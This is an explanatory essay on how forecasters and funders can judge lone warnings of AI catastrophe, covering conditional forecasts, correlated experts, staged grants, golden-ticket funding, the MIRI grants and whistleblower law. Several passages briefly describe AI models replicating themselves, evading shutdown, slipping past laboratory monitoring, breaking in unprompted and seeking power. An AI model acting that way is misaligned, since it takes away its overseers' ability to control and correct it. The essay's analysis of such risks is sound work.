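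Nobody has measured how strongly the judgments of people who warn about AI correlate, so a forecaster has to guess from how much those people share. One colleague and one outsider with separate evidence count as two independent warners, which is more than any number of colleagues whose judgments have a correlation of 0.6. An outside evaluator who runs new tests on the same model is therefore more useful than another colleague who signs the warning.

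Hubinger and Marks's agreement with Coxon makes it much more likely that Coxon described Anthropic fairly. It adds less evidence that a catastrophe is coming, because all three worked for the same company. Asking several AI systems has the same problem, since Peng and colleagues cite research showing that leading models' forecasts can be highly correlated.

### Claims that resolve early

Waiting until the end of 2029 to score the researcher would be useless to anyone who has to decide now. However, a catastrophe on that scale would probably have visible steps leading up to it, and the forecaster can ask the researcher to name some with earlier deadlines. Suppose the researcher expects that by the end of 2027 an outside evaluator will find a model that can copy itself to other computers and avoid being shut down. Both people can then give conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that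 apply only if the finding does or does not occur:

| | Forecaster | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the finding by the end of 2027 | 20% | 99% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it occurs | 6% | 99.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does not | 0.4% | 50% |
| Overall chance of catastrophe | 1.5% | 99% |

The overall chance of a crisis must equal the average of the chances with and without the finding, weighted by how likely each case is. A forecaster who would become more worried if the finding occurs must therefore become less worried if it doesn't. It also means that a sign almost everyone expects can't raise the estimate by much.

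If 2027 ends without the finding, that would be strong evidence against the researcher's understanding of AI, two years before the main deadline, because the forecaster gave that outcome an 80% chance and the researcher gave it 1%. If the finding does occur, the researcher will have given it about five times the probability the forecaster did, which is partly why the forecaster's estimate would rise to 6%.

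*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that a forecaster can also use these questions to borrow the other person's chain of events and assign their own probabilities to its links. Sometimes this shows that the two disagree about only one link, and sometimes it reveals a link the forecaster had never considered.

When the warning arrives, the forecaster should write down the restated claim, the 0.5% starting estimate and the reason for it, the range from 1 to 10, and the signs that would change the estimate. Otherwise, whatever happens will look in hindsight like what the forecaster expected.

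### Which early signs divide the two camps

In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find a few such signs that worried and unworried people could agree to wait for. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

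The sceptics and the worried group hardly changed their forecasts. The sceptics' median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. The organisers had chosen people because they disagreed strongly, and many of the worried experts came through the effective altruism community, so a random group of experts would probably have started closer together.

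The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could replicate on its own and avoid shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would persuade them. The worried group would relax somewhat if years passed without one. The participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

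The worried group and the sceptics differed on most of their other signs. The worried group's best questions were about alignment and progress in alignment research. The sceptics wanted to know whether AI would help develop lethal technologies or do harm while seeking power. The groups differed little over near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress, which dominate public argument. Both thought that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% and 88%. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics didn't expect this until 2450.

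A forecaster's list should therefore include signs from both sceptics and worried forecasters. The break-ins of 2026 are close to what the sceptics of 2023 asked for, because they happened in the real world and nobody had ordered the models to carry them out. But they do not show that a model could survive an attempt to shut it down. People on either side who said in advance which of these would count as evidence have less room to change their standards now.

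Both groups also considered whether their peers would change their minds to be highly informative. That is reasonable if the peers learn something new. But if everyone is waiting for everyone else, the first few people to change their minds could start an informational cascade.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build diagrams of linked forecasting questions. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) reports that 21 AI experts took part and that the final question was whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. The most informative earlier questions included whether AI would strip people of administrative control by 2030 and whether, by 2050, somebody would shut down an AI system for seeking power. A question that stays open until 2050 helps a forecaster judge a warning with a three-year deadline only if the event happens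 early.

### A lone reassurance

Suppose an equally eminent researcher leaves the same laboratory and says the chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2029 is one in a billion. The forecaster should use the same definition of the event and the same starting probability of 0.5%. Moving from 0.5% to one in a billion would take evidence of about 5 million to 1, 250 times as strong as the evidence needed to reach the warner's 99%. The reassurance sounds more modest than the warning only because people are used to hearing that nothing terrible will happen.

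The forecaster should also ask what this researcher has seen. A new method that reliably keeps models under control would be important evidence, especially if outsiders could test it. A remark that current models still make silly mistakes would add little, because everyone already knows that. Suppose 90% of such researchers would offer reassurance if no catastrophe were coming, and 60% would do so even if one were. The reassurance then divides the odds of catastrophe by 1.5 and lowers the estimate from 0.5% to about 0.3%.

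A forecaster should examine the motives of people who reassure as closely as those of people who warn. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and an employee who owns some of those shares could lose money if investors became alarmed. A researcher who leaves with a warning may want attention or be starting an organisation that depends on the danger being real. Reassurances can also share a source, so ten calm colleagues whose judgments have a correlation of 0.6 provide about as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones.

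Pooling can give a lone reassurance far too much influence. If one of the three people who said 1% in the earlier example had said one in a billion instead, the median would stay at 1.5% and the average at about 18%, but the geometric mean would fall from 6.5% to 0.5%. The objection to letting a single 99% dominate the average applies here too.

The reassuring researcher should also name early signs that they might be wrong. If one had said in spring 2026 that laboratories could safely contain models during tests, the break-ins would have counted against that view within months. The final deadline will be much less informative, because someone who put the risk at one in a billion and someone who put it at 1% would both have expected 2029 to end without a catastrophe.

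## How a funder should respond to a lone AI warning

A forecaster who hears the researcher's warning and settles on a probability of 1.5% still thinks it is almost certainly wrong, but by the cost threshold a funder may reasonably spend money on it. Funders also seldom back only one warning, and backing several can be worthwhile even if most prove wrong, as long as the few that prove right matter enough.

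### Twenty warnings at 5% each

Suppose a funder gives $500,000 to each of 20 people who warn of different dangers, and each has a 5% chance of being right. The grants cost $10 million in total. The chance that all 20 are wrong is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one is right is about 64%. On average, one of the 20 is right, so if catching a real danger early is worth $50 million, the average return is $50 million.

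The 64% figure is correct only if the warnings are independent. Warnings about AI often share an assumption, such as that very capable systems will try to gain power whatever goals people give them. Suppose all 20 warnings rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being true, and each has a 50% chance of being right if it is. Each warning still has a 5% chance of being right, and on average one of the 20 still is. But there is a 90% chance that the assumption is false and all 20 are wrong, so the chance that at least one is right drops to about 10%.

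Warnings that share an assumption also tend to describe the same danger, and a funder needs to catch that danger only once. The average return is then about $5 million, half the cost of the grants. A funder whose grants rest on a shared assumption should pay someone to test it, or move some of the money to people who reject it.

### Paying first for a test that could refute the warning

Suppose a departing researcher warns that a laboratory's monitoring would miss a model that copied itself to outside computers. A funder thinks the warning has a 5% chance of being right. Better monitoring would cost $10 million and would be worth $100 million if the researcher is right and nothing otherwise. For $200,000, an outside team could first try to repeat the result that alarmed the researcher. The team has a 90% chance of repeating the result if the warning is right and a 10% chance if it is wrong.

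Out of 1,000 such warnings, 50 would be right and the team would confirm 45 of them. It would also confirm 95 of the 950 wrong ones. A confirmed warning therefore has a 32% chance of being right, which is high enough to justify the $10 million. The funder could also pay $1 million for a second, equally accurate test by a team that uses different methods, which would raise the chance to 81% if it agreed with the first. These are the average results of each plan:

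| Plan | Average gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Pay for the monitoring at once | −$5.0 million |
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Pay for it if one test confirms the warning | +$2.9 million |
| Pay for it if two tests confirm the warning | +$3.2 million |

The first test provides most of the benefit because it stops the funder from spending $10 million on 86% of the warnings. It can do this only because its result might contradict the researcher. If the funder paid the researcher $200,000 to write a longer version of the argument, the result would favour the warning whether or not it was right, so the funder would learn nothing.

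The funder should go ahead with the monitoring after the first test if waiting for the second would reduce its value by more than about 8%.

Some funders already fund in stages. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, launched Project Tailwind in September 2026 for people who want to start organisations. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists Tailwind's three stages as $200,000 to $2 million, $2 million to $20 million, and $20 million to $200 million or more.

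### Ways to let a minority judgment through

A funder first has to decide which warnings to test, and committees are bad at choosing unusual ones. If three reviewers score a proposal 10, 2 and 2, its average is below that of a proposal that all three score 5. Several funders therefore let one person's enthusiasm count for more:

| Scheme | Who can approve a grant | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's "hits-based giving" | Ideally the staff member who knows the subject best | $409 million in 2025; $1 billion planned for catastrophic risks in 2026 |
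| Survival and Flourishing Fund, main round | One enthusiastic recommender can be enough | $34.3 million in 2025; $63.1 million in 2026 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, speculation grants | Any of about 40 "speculators" | About $20 million in all |
| Manifund's regranting | Any "regrantor" | $2.0 million in the 2025 cycle |
| Villum Experiment (Denmark) | Any reviewer, for one proposal | Not limited to AI |

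Coefficient Giving adopted hits-based giving in 2016, when it was called Open Philanthropy. It values a grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths the same as one certain to prevent 500. Its staff do not require strong evidence or agreement among experts, though they would worry if no expert shared their view. They also try to limit the number of people who decide, since a compromise between many people is rarely very original.

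The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on his donations. Each recommender estimates how much good each additional dollar to an applicant would do. Software then takes the recommenders in turn, each time assigning a small sum where that recommender thinks it would do the most good. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, this design favours applicants that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone finds acceptable. Recommenders can publicly disown a grant, and did so for two of the recipients listed in 2025.

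A speculation grant is faster, because one speculator can approve it alone and the recommenders review it later. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gives an example in which a speculator with a $200,000 budget approves a $50,000 grant. The recommenders later decide that it did as much good as $33,000 spent on the round's best use. If Tallinn has set a multiplier of three, $99,000 is added to the speculator's remaining $150,000, which brings the budget to $249,000.

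This rewards speculators for guessing what the recommenders will like a few months later. A speculator who backs a warning that the recommenders reject will have less to spend next time, even if the warning eventually proves right. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also says it generally does not track what grantees do after a grant, so it has little chance to correct the recommenders' mistakes.

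Manifund, a funding website, gives each of its regrantors a budget, which in 2025 was at least $100,000. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants worth $5.1 million since the programme began, or about $15,000 each. Some of the larger projects had several backers. Five regrantors gave a total of $365,000 to Forethought, a research group, although one of them, Neel Nanda, gave $200,000 of that.

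The Villum Foundation's scheme is the strictest. Three reviewers rate each proposal independently, without seeing the applicants' names. Each reviewer may also cast one decisive vote, often called a golden ticket, and the foundation tries to fund every proposal that receives one (Villum Foundation, *Villum Experiment selection process*, 2025). The Villum Foundation (2022) required a written reason for the vote. Because reviewers have only one such vote, those who use it on a mild preference can't use it on a stronger one.

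### Do these schemes find better projects?

Most of the evidence comes from successes that the funders chose themselves. Open Philanthropy cited the contraceptive pill, whose crucial early research depended on one donor, Katharine McCormick. Manifund cites the $143,000 that four regrantors gave in 2023 to start Timaeus, an AI safety research group. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026. Manifund values its early share at $7.6 million, more than it had spent on all its regranting.

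That calculation appears in a fundraising appeal and counts a large grant from another funder as proof of success. It shows that the regrantors spotted early what Coefficient Giving would later want to support, which is useful, but both could be wrong about the value of the research. A few successes also can't show whether a committee would have spent the same money better.

Golden tickets are easier to test because Villum's reviewers score proposals independently. Researchers can therefore compare the projects that needed a golden ticket to win with those that would have won on their scores alone. CFA's *A study of the influence of blind peer review* describes an Aarhus University project studying the scheme's effects. COSSA's *White House Issues ‘Golden Age of Science’ Report and 2028 Research Priorities* reports that the White House recommended golden tickets in 2026 and that part of the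 National Science Foundation is already trying them.

### The grants to MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to decide whether to fund MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. Technical advisers and outside academics reviewed MIRI's papers on the mathematical foundations of reliable AI, and most were unimpressed. Open Philanthropy concluded that the papers were roughly what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years.

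Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 even though reviewers had criticized MIRI's research. Research of this kind is hard to judge, so the reviewers might have been wrong. MIRI had also drawn attention to the dangers of AI years before most other people took them seriously.

Open Philanthropy's next grant, in 2017, was larger because a leading machine-learning researcher had praised a MIRI paper on how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. It gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. In 2018, MIRI decided to keep most new research private, which made it much harder for outsiders to check. Open Philanthropy still awarded it about $7.7 million over two years in 2020. Late that year, MIRI announced that the main research it had started in 2017 had largely failed.

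The reviewers' doubts about the research have therefore held up well. The view that MIRI was valuable for drawing attention to AI risk has too, since many people inside the leading companies now share at least part of MIRI's concern. But much of that influence came before 2016, so Open Philanthropy's money cannot have caused it. MIRI has since turned to public campaigning, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, became a bestseller in 2025. People who think the warning is exaggerated will consider that campaigning harmful.

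MIRI still divides funders. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.607 million for it, of which $1.561 million came from a group of three recommenders. The fund also simulates a recommender with the average of everyone's opinions, and that simulation allocated nothing to MIRI. Most of the money, $1.392 million, depended on MIRI raising the same amount from other donors by the end of the year. A matching condition like this lets a few enthusiasts propose a large grant, but the funder pays the full amount only if other donors are also willing to give.

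### When the most optimistic funder decides

Letting one person approve a grant is riskier when the project could do harm. Suppose 20 funders each have a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a harmful project is safe. If any one of them can pay for it, there is a 64% chance that somebody will, the same figure that made the 20 warnings attractive. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Even if everyone means well, the person who acts will usually be whoever overestimates the benefits most.

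"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" recommends that people who could each act alone give weight to the group's judgment instead of relying only on their own. A funder can do this by requiring a second funder to agree before a project goes ahead. If 20 funders each have an independent 5% chance of backing a harmful project, this rule lowers the chance that it goes ahead from 64% to 26%. The rule also blocks some good projects. If each funder has a 10% chance of seeing the merit of a good but strange idea, the chance that it gets funded falls from 88% to 61%.

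A funder should ask for a second opinion only where a mistake could hurt other people. If an outside team tries to repeat a test safely and finds nothing, the funder loses only the money. But building a model that can copy itself to prove it can be done, or publishing a new attack method, could cause the harm the warner fears.

Publicising a danger may also hasten it. In 2010 Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met the investor Peter Thiel through a conference that MIRI organised, and Thiel became an early backer of their company, DeepMind. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence. If Altman is right, donors who funded such warnings may have helped to bring the danger closer.

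The Survival and Flourishing Fund added more checks in 2026. Manifund reports that the fund asked nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. The fund's administrators also declined to process some grants that evaluators had recommended, and its chief executive admitted that the process had caused confusion and delays. Too many checks would bring back the problem the fund was designed to avoid. If any one of 20 people could veto a grant, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly thinking a good project harmful, they would block 64% of good projects.

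### Money that rewards alarm

Grants can also make warnings less informative. The warner in the first example had a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. If the hope of a grant raised both by 20 percentage points, the likelihood ratio would fall from 3 to 2. The temptation to issue warnings to win grants is larger than it was when Yudkowsky started, because Coefficient Giving alone plans to spend $1 billion on catastrophic risks in 2026.

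The best protection against bias is to pay for a test of the warning whatever the result. The funder can hire someone other than the warner to run it, agree on the method beforehand, and promise the same fee and publicity if the result is reassuring.

Funders may also mistake confidence for evidence. In a 2004 study, Paul Price and Eric Stone showed people two financial advisers' forecasts and what happened to the shares. People preferred the adviser who gave more extreme probabilities and thought that adviser more knowledgeable, even though the extra confidence was unjustified. Asking applicants for predictions that can be checked early makes it harder to win a grant on confidence alone.

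Personal ties make these mistakes harder to notice. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in 2016 that its staff were often friends with the people best placed to advise it or receive its money. Soares and Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, were two of the six recommenders in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main group in 2025. The fund's rules have stopped recommenders from funding organizations in which they have a conflict of interest, but the rules can't remove assumptions that friends and colleagues share.

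### Paying critics

A funder who shares the warner's assumptions should pay people who dispute those assumptions to make their case. In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its views on AI. One of the two $50,000 first prizes went to economists who argued that interest rates showed no sign that investors expected AI to transform the world soon. Another winning essay estimated a less than 1% chance that AI systems would by default learn to deceive their trainers.

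Such support is still unusual. None of the 13 funders that Manifund profiled in November 2026 advertises a programme for people who think the danger is exaggerated. Critics have other wealthy backers. Investors and technology executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, committed more than $100 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict regulation of AI. But political advertising doesn't test a warning, and a sceptic who depends on AI companies for money has a conflict of interest. A safety funder could pay independent critics to look for faults in the warnings it is about to support, for a small fraction of the cost of the grants.

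### Protecting insiders who warn

Asking an insider what happened is sometimes the easiest way to test a warning, but the insider may not be free to answer. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the demand after journalists exposed it.

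A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage safety risks, and reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can investigate. Large developers must also let employees report problems internally and anonymously. The law gives less help to contractors and employees in other jobs, and it does not cover public statements like the one Jacob Coxon made when he resigned. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect a wider group of workers nationwide.

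The European Union's whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. An insider who reports a danger that breaks no rule may still have no protection.

Legal protection makes it harder to judge whether a warning is sincere. Kokotajlo's willingness to lose money was good evidence that he was sincere, and a warning from someone who risks nothing will be weaker evidence. But that drawback is small if protection also leads more insiders to describe the tests that alarmed them.

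Funders can also pay for help that the law doesn't provide. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $251,000 for OAISIS, now called the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which helps insiders put questions to independent experts anonymously and without revealing confidential information. An employee worried about a test result can then find out whether it is as alarming as it looks before deciding whether to resign.
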